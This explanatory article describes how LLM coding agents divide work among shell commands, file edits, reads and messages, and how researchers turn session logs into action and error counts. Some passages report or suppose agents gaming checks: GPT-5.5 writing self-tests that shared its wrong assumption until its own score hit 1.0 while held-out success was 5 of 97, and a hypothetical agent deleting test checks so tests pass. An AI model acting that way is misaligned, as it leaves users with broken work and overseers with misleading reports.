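# How LLM coding agents divide their actions between running commands and generating text, and where their errors concentrate

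## How a coding agent session is built from text and commands

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to do programming work in a codebase. It reads files, runs tests, changes code and reports back to the user. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in GitHub Copilot. Older code-completion tools suggested the next few lines and left a programmer to accept, run and check them. A coding agent also runs the code itself, and may take dozens of actions before it replies.

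The language model inside a coding agent takes in text and generates more text. It cannot open a file or start a program. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". A second program, called the harness (or scaffold in some research papers), offers the model a set of tools, carries out its requests and returns the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as such a harness, and adds that without tools the model can only respond with text. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Simon Willison summarizes the arrangement as "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

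### The loop

A tool is an operation that the harness carries out on request, such as running a command in a shell (the program that executes typed commands), reading a file or replacing text in a file. When a user types a request, the harness combines it with general instructions and descriptions of the available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's Codex, where it repeats until the model stops making tool calls and writes a message for the user.

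Willison's *How coding agents work* uses a toy example to show how text can trigger an action. Under the harness's instructions, a model that needs the weather should end its reply with the name of a weather function and a city, between two agreed markers. When the user asks about San Francisco, the model writes that string. The harness finds the markers, probably by simple pattern matching, calls the function and adds the answer (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the conversation as more text, and the model can then reply to the user. Anthropic's early interface worked the same way. According to Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, the model wrote a specially formatted block, and developers had to register the block's closing marker as a stop signal so that generation ended there.

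Current systems give the harness a more structured record, with the tool's name and its arguments in separate fields. Bolin shows an example from Codex in which the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which displays a file. Codex runs the command and appends the output under the same identifier as the request. The model generates the request the same way it generates a sentence of English, although the result looks more like code.

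The model also keeps nothing between calls. Willison describes LLMs as stateless, which means the harness has to resend the whole conversation with every call. A test result from ten minutes ago therefore affects the agent only if it is still in the prompt. The prompt has a maximum length, and when a session approaches it, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

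### One short session

Anthropic, in the documentation of its Agent SDK (a kit for building programs on the Claude Code loop), walks through the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The session runs like this:

1. The model requests the shell command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model requests two files, `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts`. The harness returns their contents.
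3. The model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and then another run of `npm test`. The harness makes the edit and runs the command, and all three tests pass.
4. The model writes a message with no tool call in it: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The harness shows the message to the user and stops.

When a command ends, it also returns an exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for a problem. Test runners normally return a non-zero code when a test fails, so the first `npm test` ends in an error and the second does not.

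A session lasts from opening the agent to closing it. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before it hands back control. A step is one call to the model plus any tool calls in its reply. The `auth.ts` session has one turn, four steps and five tool calls (two test runs, two file reads and an edit). If the user had replied "now do the same for the billing module", a second turn would have begun in the same session, with the first still in the prompt.

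Studies and vendors define "step" and "turn" differently, so their counts for the same session differ. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers' Claude Code and Codex sessions, uses "step" as above but calls a turn a "request". Anthropic uses "turn" for one pass through the loop, so it counts four turns in the `auth.ts` example. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues), a study of GitHub Copilot, counts every model call and every tool call as a separate step, which gives nine steps for the same session.

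The session stops at the fourth step because the reply contains no tool call, which is the loop's only test of whether the work is over. The sentence "all three tests pass now" is true here, but the harness would have shown it even if it were false, because the loop doesn't compare it with the output of `npm test`. The closing message may also be a question to the user, as Bolin points out, and a turn can end with no closing message. Developers can cap the number of passes through the loop. With a cap of two, the `auth.ts` run would have stopped after the file reads, with an error status and the bug still in place.

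### Four kinds of action

Most of what a coding agent does falls into four kinds of action. The model generates text in all four, and they differ in what the harness then does with that text.

| Kind of action | What the model writes | What the harness does | In the `auth.ts` session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | A file path or a search pattern | Returns the contents or the matches | Reads the source file and its tests |
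| Running commands | A shell command | Runs it and returns the output and exit code | Runs `npm test` twice |
| Editing files | New code and the place where it belongs | Changes the file, or rejects the edit | Changes `auth.ts` |
| Writing messages | Prose | Shows it to the user | "Fixed the auth bug..." |

Editing falls between running commands and writing prose. The agent generates code and writes it to a file, but nothing runs the code at that moment, so a flaw may surface at the next test run, months later, or never. Many models also generate reasoning, which is text that works through the problem before the reply. No tool acts on it directly, and outsiders can seldom study it, since Claude Code and Codex both store it in encrypted form, according to Zhu and colleagues.

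The boundaries between kinds of action also depend on the harness. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for reading files, whereas the Codex example above reads one through the shell with `cat`. Some harnesses give the model only a shell, so every file read and edit is a command. How these cases are classified depends on the rules for turning logs into counts.

The harness can also block the model's actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user must approve each file edit and shell command. In its automatic mode, now the usual starting mode in the terminal, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic, when an action is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Such controls may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox, which limits file and network access,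 applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

### A command that stayed text

In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a model has to build a working AI agent for a business. A main agent talks to a simulated client and delegates the coding to a subagent, which works from the main agent's written instructions and has only a shell as its tool. In one case that shows where the boundary between text and action lies, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model, was building a reservations agent for an airline.

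On the main agent's fourth pass through the loop, the subagent's model wrote a valid shell command that would have declared the work complete and printed a report file. But it wrote the command as an ordinary message, and the reply's tool call field was empty, so nothing ran. The harness rejected the reply with a notice that every response must include at least one tool call. The command could run only if the model passed it as the argument of a call to the shell tool.

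During the build, the harness logged 80 formatting errors of this general kind, the main agent called the subagent 32 times, and the run reached its limit of 40 passes without delivering anything. Srivastava and colleagues note that the excerpt shows one mechanism and may not represent all 80 rejected replies.

The effect of the slip depended on the harness. In Claude Code or Codex, a turn normally ends when the agent replies without a tool call, so the stray command would have gone to the user as the agent's final message and the loop would have stopped without an error.

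### Three senses of "error"

An "error" by a coding agent can mean any of three things, and where errors concentrate depends on the meaning.

A call failure is a tool call that returns an error. The command exits with a non-zero code, or the harness rejects an edit because the text to be replaced is not in the file. Call failures are easy to find because the harness records the result of every call.

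A mistake is a wrong assumption about the code or the request, a piece of wrong code, or a false statement to the user, and it may raise no error message. Srivastava and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was building a support agent for bank customers. The environment offered tools to look up a customer by email or by name, but GPT-5.5 assumed there were none. One of the five test scenarios it wrote for itself rewarded asking the customer for an internal ID instead. A later round of optimisation added code that refused anyone who supplied an email or a name. The build's score on its own tests rose from 0.785 to 0.976 to 1.0, at which point the optimiser reported nothing left to fix. On the benchmark's held-out scenarios, the finished agent succeeded in 5 of 97. The two scores come from different samples and different measures, and Srivastava and colleagues do not claim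 that the refusal explains every failure. But the tests gave no warning of the wrong assumption because a test that shares it with the code will pass.

A task failure is a session or benchmark run whose final result is wrong or is rejected by a hidden test suite or the user. It can happen even when every tool call runs without error. In another of the bank builds, Claude Opus 4.8 built an agent that successfully ran the tool for transferring a customer to a human. But the agent gave the reason for the transfer as free text where the bank's system required a structured code, so the system filed the case under "other" and the scenario counted as failed.

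An error count can depend heavily on how errors are defined. GPT-OSS-120B's stray command was a formatting mistake in its reply, and the build that contained it ended in task failure. Because the command was never a tool call, a count of failed calls would exclude it, but a count of the harness's error messages would include it and the other 79.

Failing tests raise the opposite difficulty. In the `auth.ts` session, the first `npm test` exits with a non-zero code and is logged as a call failure, although the agent did nothing wrong. It ran the tests to find out which ones failed, and the output showed it where to look. If the tests had passed, the agent would have been worse off, because it would have had a report of failing tests but no failure to study. Similarly, when a programmer asks an agent to write a test that reproduces a bug before fixing it, the test is useful only if it fails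 at first. The standard search command `grep` also returns a non-zero code when it finds no match, and that may be what the agent needed to know, for example to confirm that a function is not used anywhere else.

A reader has to see a command and its output to tell a useful failing test from a mistyped command. Large datasets often leave these out to protect users. The Copilot records that Liu and colleagues analysed include the name of each tool and whether the call succeeded, but not its arguments, so the two kinds of failure can look alike.

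A zero exit code needs the same caution. Suppose the agent had made the `auth.ts` tests pass by deleting the checks inside them. The second `npm test` would still have exited with zero, the log would have shown a clean recovery, and the closing message that all three tests pass would have been true, but the login code would still have been broken.

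## How session logs are turned into counts of actions

Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session by default. To find out how often an agent runs commands, and how often the commands fail, a researcher has to turn these logs into a table of actions. The researcher must decide what to keep, what to count as one action and how to sort the actions into types. Two researchers who decide differently can get quite different answers from the same log.

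### What the logs contain

The two products use different file formats, but Zhu and colleagues found the same six kinds of event in both: session metadata (such as the model's name and the permission mode), user messages, reasoning, text the agent shows to the user, tool calls with their full arguments, and tool results. Every event has a timestamp. The log records the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for every model call.

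Researchers can count tool calls exactly from these logs, but comparing commands with prose is harder. The reasoning is encrypted, so they can count reasoning events but cannot tell whether the model was planning a command or drafting an explanation. The token count covers a whole model call, so if a reply contains both a sentence for the user and a shell command, researchers have to estimate the split, for example from the number of characters in each. Unlike Claude Code logs, Codex logs report reasoning tokens separately.

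Logs of benchmark runs can lack clock times. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed public logs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, through a monitor that scores an agent's "frustration" from its errors. The score was meant to fade over time, but the logs had no clock times and the replay code set the interval between actions to zero seconds, so the score never faded. Modgil found the fault in an audit after publishing the first results and corrected the explanation given for them.

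### Cleaning the log

To compare Claude Code and Codex, Zhu and colleagues convert both kinds of log to the same set of columns, with one row per step. Fields with similar names do not always mean the same thing. Claude Code reports newly processed input tokens and tokens reread from a cache in separate fields, whereas Codex reports total input tokens and the cached part of that total. Adding Codex's two fields together would count the cached tokens twice.

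Tool running times have a similar problem. Codex reports how long each tool ran, but for Claude Code, Zhu and colleagues had to use the time between the call and its result, which can include a wait for the user's approval. For the Codex calls with both measures, the time from call to result totaled 418 hours and the reported running time totaled 342 hours.

Some messages logged as user messages do not come from the user. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied the logs behind a 21,000-line Python tool written entirely by Claude models over several weeks. The user messages included 274 notifications from background tasks and 19 commands to condense the session's history. Leith removed these, which left 678 instructions. Keeping them would have inflated the count by 43%.

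The log can also contain the same event more than once. Leith found that Claude Code logs earlier events again at each compaction, when the harness replaces older material with a summary. Each event has a unique identifier, so a researcher can remove the copies by keeping one event per identifier.

Without that step, a session with three compactions might contain its opening commands four times. Zhu and colleagues detected compaction in only 120 of 2,676 Claude Code sessions, but those sessions averaged 2.4 compactions each and by nature have a lot of material to repeat. Zhu and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates from their trace.

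Like the Copilot records, the trace that Zhu and colleagues released omits the text of commands. A researcher who wants a finer classification therefore has to label the commands before deleting their text and publish the labels with the data.

### What counts as one action

A researcher can count turns, steps, tool calls or single commands. Steps and calls give fairly similar totals because most steps contain one call. Zhu and colleagues' trace, for example, has 357,161 steps and 432,510 tool calls. Commands can far outnumber calls, since one shell call can contain many commands.

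Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, counted individual commands in 15,389 runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weights model. The model's only tool was a terminal, and it could send several commands in one reply. The 93,287 replies with at least one recognisable command contained about 292,000 commands, or roughly three each. In 48.0% of these replies the model both inspected something and changed something, so a single label per reply would leave out one of those two kinds of action.

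Codex can also spread one command over several calls. It moves long-running commands to the background, and the model then uses `write_stdin` to wait for them or interrupt them. Zhu and colleagues had timings for about 253,000 Codex calls, of which about 184,000 were to `exec_command`, the main tool for starting a command, and about 61,000 were to `write_stdin`. Counting both as command execution overstates the number of commands by about a third. If a background command fails, the error may arrive in the result of a `write_stdin` call, so a count by tool name would list the failure under the wrong tool.

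Leith has some evidence that labelling is more reliable when compound items are split first. Two AI systems, Codex and Claude, independently labelled 50 user instructions that each contained several requests. They agreed exactly on 52% of the whole instructions, and on 76.6% of the 128 parts after splitting. These were English instructions rather than shell commands, but compound commands raise the same difficulty because no single label fits an item that does two things.

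### Four ways to sort actions

The simplest method is to count tool names, which the log records directly. Zhu and colleagues found 54 different tools in their Claude Code logs and 31 in their Codex logs. But a tool name identifies the part of the harness that handled a request, and two harnesses may handle the same request differently.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 logs from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings. When Claude Opus 4.7 worked in Claude Code, 90.5% of its file reads went through the dedicated reading tool. When GPT-5.5 worked in Codex, none did, because it reads files through the shell. A comparison by tool name would therefore count most of Claude's file reads and miss all of GPT-5.5's.

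A second method classifies the shell commands themselves, typically as reading, searching, editing, testing or other. This is the only workable method for agents that have no tool but the shell, because a count by tool name would label all their actions as shell. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) used five action types of this kind for one such agent, mini SWE-agent, in *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?*

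In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) gave each action one of 13 symbols, some of which also record the action's result. They studied 9,374 logs from 19 agents that had attempted the same 500 SWE-bench tasks. Three symbols stand for ways of finding code, four for edits (a clean edit, one followed by a syntax error, one followed by an import error, or a repeat edit to the same file) and four for checks (a pass, a test failure, a runtime error, or a script that reproduces the bug). The last two cover setup and everything else.

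The symbols can distinguish runs with similar action counts. Two agents that tried to fix the same bug in Django, a web framework, took 37 and 36 actions, but one made no syntax errors and the other made 28.

Because the symbols mix actions with results, they also classify some cases poorly. No symbol covers an edit that the harness rejects. An edit that breaks the syntax of a file the agent has already changed fits two symbols. A new test that fails because it correctly reproduces a bug gets the same symbol as one that fails because the agent's fix is wrong.

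Badertdinov and Golubev record each action separately from its result. Their parser applies fixed rules to each tool call and its output, and assigns the call to one of ten categories: exploring the codebase, searching it, reading a file, changing a file, running a test suite, inspecting earlier changes, building or installing packages, other operations, operations that do not touch the codebase, and unknown. Separate labels show whether a changed file was a test and whether the agent created, edited or deleted it.

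| Scheme | What it sorts | Result of the action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names | Tool calls | Separate | Puts all shell use in one group |
| Five types | Shell commands | Separate | Depends on reading commands correctly |
| 13 symbols | Actions with their results | Part of the symbol | No symbol for a rejected edit |
| Ten operations | Tool calls | Separate | Parser errors, especially for edits |

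Badertdinov and Golubev checked the ten-operation parser by having six AI models label 500 actions without seeing the parser's answers. They accepted a label only if at least five of the six models agreed, which happened for 94.0% of the actions. The parser matched the accepted operation in 82.4% of cases. It was less reliable at identifying whether the file was a test (77.0%) and whether the agent had created, edited or deleted it (68.8%).

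By design, the sample included many rare and ambiguous commands, so the parser may be more accurate on ordinary logs. But no human labelled the actions, and the six models may make the same mistakes. Because more than one in six labels is disputed, a difference of a few percentage points between two agents' shares of each action type could come from the parser, especially if the agents use different harnesses.

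### Files written through the shell

Edits are the actions most easily missed when counting by tool name, because an agent with a shell can create a file without calling an editing tool. For example, `cat notes.txt` displays a file, while `cat > notes.txt` uses the same program to write the text that follows into one.

In the DeepSeek-V3.2 runs, Yang and colleagues found 88,208 uses of `cat`, of which 50.9% wrote files. These writes made up 29.2% of the 153,496 commands that acted on the system, more than any other kind. Another 4.5% wrote files with `echo`, which otherwise only displays text. Counting every use of `cat` as reading would have inflated the number of inspection commands by 32%. These figures come from one model in a harness with no editing tool, so the distortion may not usually be this large.

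Both the harness and the model strongly affect how agents edit. According to Badertdinov and Golubev, Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with the dedicated editing tool in Claude Code. In a more generic harness similar to SWE-agent, an open-source research agent, it made 37.0% that way and 24.4% by sending text to a file through the shell.

GPT-5.5 often edits a file by running a short Python script that rewrites it. It made 69.0% of its edits this way in the generic harness and 54.6% in Codex, where only 30.9% went through the editing tool. A researcher who counted only calls to Codex's editing tool would miss more than two thirds of GPT-5.5's edits and record most of them as commands.

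These scripts are also hard to classify by program name. Yang and colleagues correctly classify `python3` as running a script, but some of those scripts may have written files. If so, the two percentages above understate how much writing happened through the shell. Yang and colleagues also list `git` among the commands that act on the system, although `git status` and `git diff` only show its current state. Badertdinov and Golubev class those two as inspection.

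A rule for classifying commands that works for one model can fail on a later one. The program `sed` can edit a file, but `sed -n` is often used to print a few of its lines. In the same generic harness, `sed -n` accounted for 6.9% of file reads by Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% by Claude Opus 5. A rule that counts every `sed` command as an edit would therefore misclassify few of the first model's file reads but more than half of the second's.

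### Missed and invented failures

A count of failures depends on what the log marks as an error. The usual guide is the exit code, but a shell normally returns only the code of the last command in a chain. If an agent runs a test suite and passes the output to `tail`, which prints the last few lines, the exit code is zero when the tests fail but `tail` succeeds. To find the failure, a researcher has to read the output, for example by matching the line where the test runner prints how many tests passed and failed.

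A researcher can also lose failures by logging tool calls with a hook that runs only after successful calls, because the log then omits the failed ones and every call appears to have succeeded. A hook is a small program that runs at a fixed point in the agent's loop, such as after a tool call. Some harnesses let users install hooks, which are a convenient way to keep a simple log. Modgil released one for Claude Code that records the time, the tool's name and the status of the result. A researcher can check for missing failures by comparing the hook's records with the harness's own session log, call by call.

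Analysts also need to know which program wrote a log. The first version of Modgil's paper said that a Claude Code hook had recorded the timing of five debugging runs, but the records came from a separate script that used the same format and drove an OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini. The measured time between actions (a median of 1.53 seconds) did not change, but it described a small, fast model in a custom loop, so Modgil had to narrow the paper's claim about coding agents in general.

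A nonzero exit code can also make a working command look like a failure, but the specific number often shows the difference. `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match and 2 when the search fails, for instance because the file does not exist. The Python test runner `pytest` returns 1 when a test fails and 4 when the command is invalid. If a log keeps the number, researchers can separate commands that worked but gave an unwelcome result from commands that failed.

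A test failure recorded in a log may be one the agent wanted. Leith searched the Claude logs for cases in which a test failed, the agent edited something and a test of the same code then passed. Fixing a bug produces this sequence, but so does the way Claude checked its own tests, which was to break the code on purpose, confirm that a test failed and then undo the change.

To tell the two apart, Leith had Claude Sonnet 5 read the surrounding conversation and decide whether each case was a fault in the code, a fault in the test, a change the agent had not carried through to related tests, or a deliberate break. A person then checked every case the model had called a fault and found two mistakes. Leith does not report a check of the cases the model called deliberate, so any real bug with that label would be missing from the count.

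### Error rate and concentration ratio

Once every action has a type and a result, two calculations show where failures concentrate. Let *n* be the number of calls of one type and *f* the number of those that failed. Let *N* and *F* be the same totals for all types together. The error rate of the type is the share of its calls that failed:

error rate = *f* / *n*

The concentration ratio compares the type's share of all failures with its share of all calls:

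concentration ratio = (*f* / *F*) ÷ (*n* / *N*)

A ratio of 2 means that the type accounts for twice as many failures as its share of calls would predict. Rearranging the fractions gives:

(*f* / *F*) ÷ (*n* / *N*) = (*f* / *n*) ÷ (*F* / *N*)

The right-hand side is the type's error rate divided by the overall error rate. So the ratio adds no information if the reader already has both rates, but it makes agents with very different overall rates easier to compare.

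The ratio for a type of call cannot exceed *N* / *n*, the inverse of that type's share of calls, and reaches this maximum when every failure belongs to that type. A type with 80% of the calls cannot have a ratio above 1.25, while one with 5% can reach 20. A modest ratio for command execution may only mean that the agent runs a lot of commands, so the reader also needs the error rate to interpret it.

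Both calculations also require the same set of calls in the numerator and denominator, which is easy to get wrong when combining published figures. Badertdinov and Golubev include malformed and rejected calls in an agent's total number of actions. But when they compute the share of each operation, they count only the calls that ran, excluding unknown calls and those that did not touch the codebase. Both choices are reasonable, but dividing a failure count that includes rejected calls by a share that excludes them would give a ratio with no clear meaning.

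### Ten calls counted three ways

The following log is invented. The agent has a shell tool called Bash and dedicated tools for reading and editing files. Its task is to fix how a program handles dates in leap years.

| Call | Tool | Request | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | `dates.py` | Success | Read the code |
| 2 | Bash | `grep -rn old_parse .` | Exit code 1 | Confirmed that nothing uses an old function |
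| 3 | Bash | `cat > test_leap.py` and the text of a test | Exit code 0 | Created a test file |
| 4 | Bash | `python -m pytest test_leap.py` | Exit code 127 | Failed because the machine has no program called `python` |
| 5 | Bash | `pytest test_leap.py` | Exit code 1 | Reproduced the bug, as intended |
| 6 | Edit | `dates.py` | Rejected | Failed because the text to be replaced was not in the file |
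| 7 | Bash | `cat dates.py` | Exit code 0 | Read the code again |
| 8 | Edit | `dates.py` | Success | Fixed the bug |
| 9 | Bash | `pytest test_leap.py` | Exit code 0 | Confirmed the fix |
| 10 | Bash | `sed -i` on `README.md`, then `git diff` | Exit code 0 | Corrected the documentation and reviewed the changes |

In a count by tool name, every Bash call counts as running a command and every error result counts as a failure. The ten calls then come to seven commands, one read and two edits, with four failures.

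Counting by program name splits call 10 into two actions, for a total of 11. The `grep`, `cat` and `git diff` commands now count as reading, and `sed` counts as editing. There are still four failures, but one is now a reading failure because `grep` returned exit code 1.

Counting by effect moves the `cat` in call 3 to editing, since it wrote a file. It also drops the errors in calls 2 and 5, because both commands worked as intended. The two remaining failures are the missing `python` program and the rejected edit.

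| Counted by | Reading and searching | Running commands | Editing | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 10% of actions, ratio 0 | 70%, ratio 1.07 | 20%, ratio 1.25 | 40% |
| Program name | 45%, ratio 0.55 | 27%, ratio 1.83 | 27%, ratio 0.92 | 36% |
| Effect | 36%, ratio 0 | 27%, ratio 1.83 | 36%, ratio 1.38 | 18% |

The agent did the same things each time, but running commands falls from 70% of its actions to 27%, and the overall error rate falls by more than half. Where errors concentrate also changes. When actions are counted by tool name, editing has the highest ratio. By program name, running commands has the highest, and editing falls below the average of 1. By effect, both editing and running commands are above 1. For example, one of the four edits in the last row failed (25%), compared with two of all 11 actions (18.2%), which gives a ratio of 1.38.

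With so few calls, a single failure can change the ranking. If the edit in call 6 had succeeded, editing would have had a ratio of zero in every row. The same problem affects large datasets whenever a type is rare, so a high ratio for a rarely used tool should appear with the number of calls.

Errors in data collection would distort the table further. If Claude Code had compacted the session after call 6 and written the first six calls to the log again, a count by tool name would show 16 calls and eight failures, raising the overall error rate from 40% to 50%. If the log had come from a hook that runs only after successful calls, it would contain six calls and no failures. The shell's share of the calls would still look plausible, at 67%, but every error rate would be zero, and calculating the concentration ratio would require dividing by zero.

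## What share of actions, tokens and time each kind takes

Counts of real sessions differ about as much as the three counts of the invented log. Commands make up roughly 22% of tool calls in the largest dataset, which covers GitHub Copilot, and 76% in TraceLab, the collection of Claude Code and Codex logs. The gap comes partly from the tools each harness offers and partly from differences in users and tasks. An agent reads hundreds of times more tokens than it writes, and a few slow commands account for most of the tools' running time.

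### Three datasets

The Copilot figures come from telemetry that the coding agent sent from Visual Studio and VS Code in the first week of June 2026. Liu and colleagues analysed a sample of 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users in the United States, with 95 million turns, 761 million model calls and 775 million tool calls.

`get_file` accounts for 35.0% of those tool calls, the tool that runs a command in the terminal for 17.0%, and the tool that replaces a string in a file for 9.8%. Liu and colleagues give shares for 15 tools. When the tools are grouped by name, reading and searching make up about 52% of calls, commands and builds 22%, and edits 19%. The other 7% are updates to the agent's plan and calls to rarely used tools.

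The 52% for reading includes `get_errors` (1.9%), which appears to fetch error messages from the editor and could also belong with builds. It excludes files the agent read through the terminal. Reading would have a smaller share if model replies were counted instead of calls, because Copilot often requests several files at once (`get_file` batches average 1.7 calls), while commands almost always come singly.

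TraceLab is far smaller, but its logs are more detailed. It contains 4,265 sessions that 43 developers recorded between September 2025 and June 2026 during their own work, mostly building and evaluating research systems. In the post releasing the data, Zhu and colleagues report that 76% of the 432,510 tool calls ran shell commands, 11% edited files and 9% read or searched files. The rest were planning, web lookups and calls to subagents.

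*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed a tool from the company Entire that records coding-agent sessions. The first version, from April 2026, has almost 6,000 sessions from more than 200 repositories. After removing data that seemed to come from bots, Baumann and colleagues sorted about 308,000 tool calls. A third ran shell commands, 31% read or searched files and 22% edited files.

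By the dataset's September 2026 version, its table had grown to cover almost two million tool calls, and the shell's share of them had risen to 45.9%.

| | Copilot | TraceLab | SWE-chat (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 775 million | 432,510 | About 308,000 |
| Users | 3.2 million Copilot users | 43 developers in a research group | Open-source developers who chose to log sessions |
| Running commands | 22% | 76% | 33% (46% in September) |
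| Reading and searching | 52% | 9% | 31% |
| Editing files | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Other | 7% | 4% | 13% |

None of the three is a random sample of programmers. SWE-chat also misses most failed sessions, because a user who discards all of the agent's work never commits the log. Entire's own repository supplied a little under a fifth of the sessions in the April version.

### Why the shell's share runs from 22% to 76%

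A large part of the range comes from differences between harnesses. Copilot and Claude Code have a dedicated tool for reading files, so a call that counts as reading in either of them would count as a command in Codex.

The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, breaks down tool calls by product, using a later and larger pool of 665,453 steps. In Claude Code, the shell tool Bash has 159,000 calls, Read has 64,000 and Edit has 37,000. Together they make up 85.0% of calls, so Bash accounts for about 52%. The three most used Codex tools are `exec_command` with 252,000 calls, `write_stdin` with 76,000 and `exec` with 47,000, and none of them is a dedicated reading tool.

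The combined 76% shell share therefore describes neither product well. Codex supplied only 37% of TraceLab's sessions but 67% of its tool calls, because its sessions averaged 183 calls against 53 for Claude Code. If Bash also made up 52% of Claude Code calls in the original trace, the shell must have made up about 88% of Codex calls. Developers with the same habits who used Codex less would have a lower combined share.

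Codex's `write_stdin` calls, which are mostly waits, slightly inflate the shell's share. Zhu and colleagues' 76% almost certainly includes them, since the other shell tools are too small to reach that total. Removing the roughly 61,000 `write_stdin` calls with timings would lower the share to about 72%. The drop is small because Codex does nearly everything else through the shell too.

The shell's share also depends on how calls are sorted. Baumann and colleagues count the search commands `grep` and `rg` as searching even when the agent runs them in the shell. The whole search category is 10% of calls in the April version, so a count by tool name would put the shell's share between 33% and 43%.

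Even 43% is well below the 52% for Claude Code in TraceLab, although about 85% of SWE-chat's April data also came from Claude Code. The remaining difference probably reflects the users and their work. Research on computer systems involves many builds and experiments, which run as commands. SWE-chat selects for work that ends in a commit, which may be why `git`, the program that records changes, accounts for 12% of all SWE-chat calls.

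The mix of actions varies between users even within one product, Copilot. Liu and colleagues sorted its users into five groups by what their agents did. The largest group, with 41.7% of users, mostly had the agent read and search. Another 11.0% mostly had it run terminal commands. A group they call coders, with 30.4% of users, had a balanced mix of reading, editing and running. Coders had a median of 50 turns in the week, against 2 to 7 in the other groups, so the overall Copilot mix probably reflects their habits more than any other group's.

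The share of each kind of action also depends on what users ask for. In the April version of SWE-chat, the most common specific purpose of a user's message was to understand existing code (19.0%), ahead of writing new code (13.4%), operations with `git` (13.4%) and debugging (13.0%). Within each turn, an agent tends to read and search first, edit and build later, and finish with a `git` command, a build or an edit. A request for an explanation ends during the reading phase, so a dataset with many such requests has a higher share of reading, whichever agent its users prefer.

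The rise in SWE-chat's shell share, from 33% to 46%, is harder to explain. Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from about 85% to 68.8% between the two versions, so some of the rise could come from agents that rely more on the shell. But if Claude Code's mix had stayed the same and every agent's sessions had the same number of calls, the other agents would have had to use the shell for about 99% of their calls to produce the whole rise. More likely, the shell-heavy agents also had longer sessions, as Codex did in TraceLab, or Claude Code itself began to run more commands.

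### Seven agents on the same tasks

A benchmark can hold the users and the tasks constant. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven agents the same 199 tasks, nearly all of them requests to add a feature to Scorch, an open-source tool for numerical computing. Each agent worked in its own published harness, received each task as one message and had two hours to complete it.

The table gives the median number of edits per run and the median number of lines changed, separately for runs that passed the project's tests and runs that failed them.

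| Model and harness | Edits, passed | Edits, failed | Lines changed, passed | Lines changed, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 11 | 10 | 808 | 897 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 8 | 9 | 800 | 690 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 12 | 19 | 693 | 774 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 6 | 13 | 591 | 854 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 5 | 13 | 485 | 758 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 8 | 12 | 324 | 418 |
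| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 11 | 12 | 334 | 518 |

The three OpenAI models edited 1.6 to 2.6 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, while the two Claude models edited about equally often in both. Claude Opus 4.7 made 69 tool calls whether it passed or failed, while every other agent made 5 to 48 more calls when it failed. For the Codex agents, most of the extra calls were reads and searches. The mix of actions in a Codex session therefore depends much more on how well the work is going than it does in a Claude Opus 4.7 session.

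Edits also vary in size, so two agents with the same share of edits can write very different amounts of code. Qwen3-Coder and Claude Opus 4.7 both made 11 edits in a typical successful run, but Claude changed 2.4 times as many lines.

Each agent passed a different set of tasks, so the columns for passed runs are not directly comparable. If the edit counts cover only calls to editing tools, they leave out the many files that GPT-5.5 changes by running a short script. The benchmark is also a poor guide to how often agents run commands, because every task ended with a note telling the agent not to run the test suite. Nothing enforced the note, and agents could still run build commands, but it discouraged one of the most common uses of the shell.

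### Turns with no tool call

In 20.2% of Copilot turns, the agent makes one model call, uses no tools and replies with text. Liu and colleagues found this group by clustering turns based on tools, number of model calls, token use and other features of how they ran. The table shows every group except the 9.1% of turns with long runs of failed calls.

| Type of turn | What the agent does | Median model calls | Share of turns |
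|---|---|---|---|
| Long reading | Reads and searches, in about seven rounds of tool calls | 9 | 30.5% |
| Text only | Answers without using a tool | 1 | 20.2% |
| Editing | Alternates between reading, editing and building | 5 | 19.0% |
| Other short turns | Mostly reads, with little change to the code | 4 | 13.2% |
| Long command runs | Works mostly in the terminal | 7 | 8.1% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the text-only turns as reasoning, planning or explanation. The telemetry contains no text, so it can't confirm this. If a model mistakenly wrote a command as an ordinary message, as GPT-OSS-120B did, the turn would look the same.

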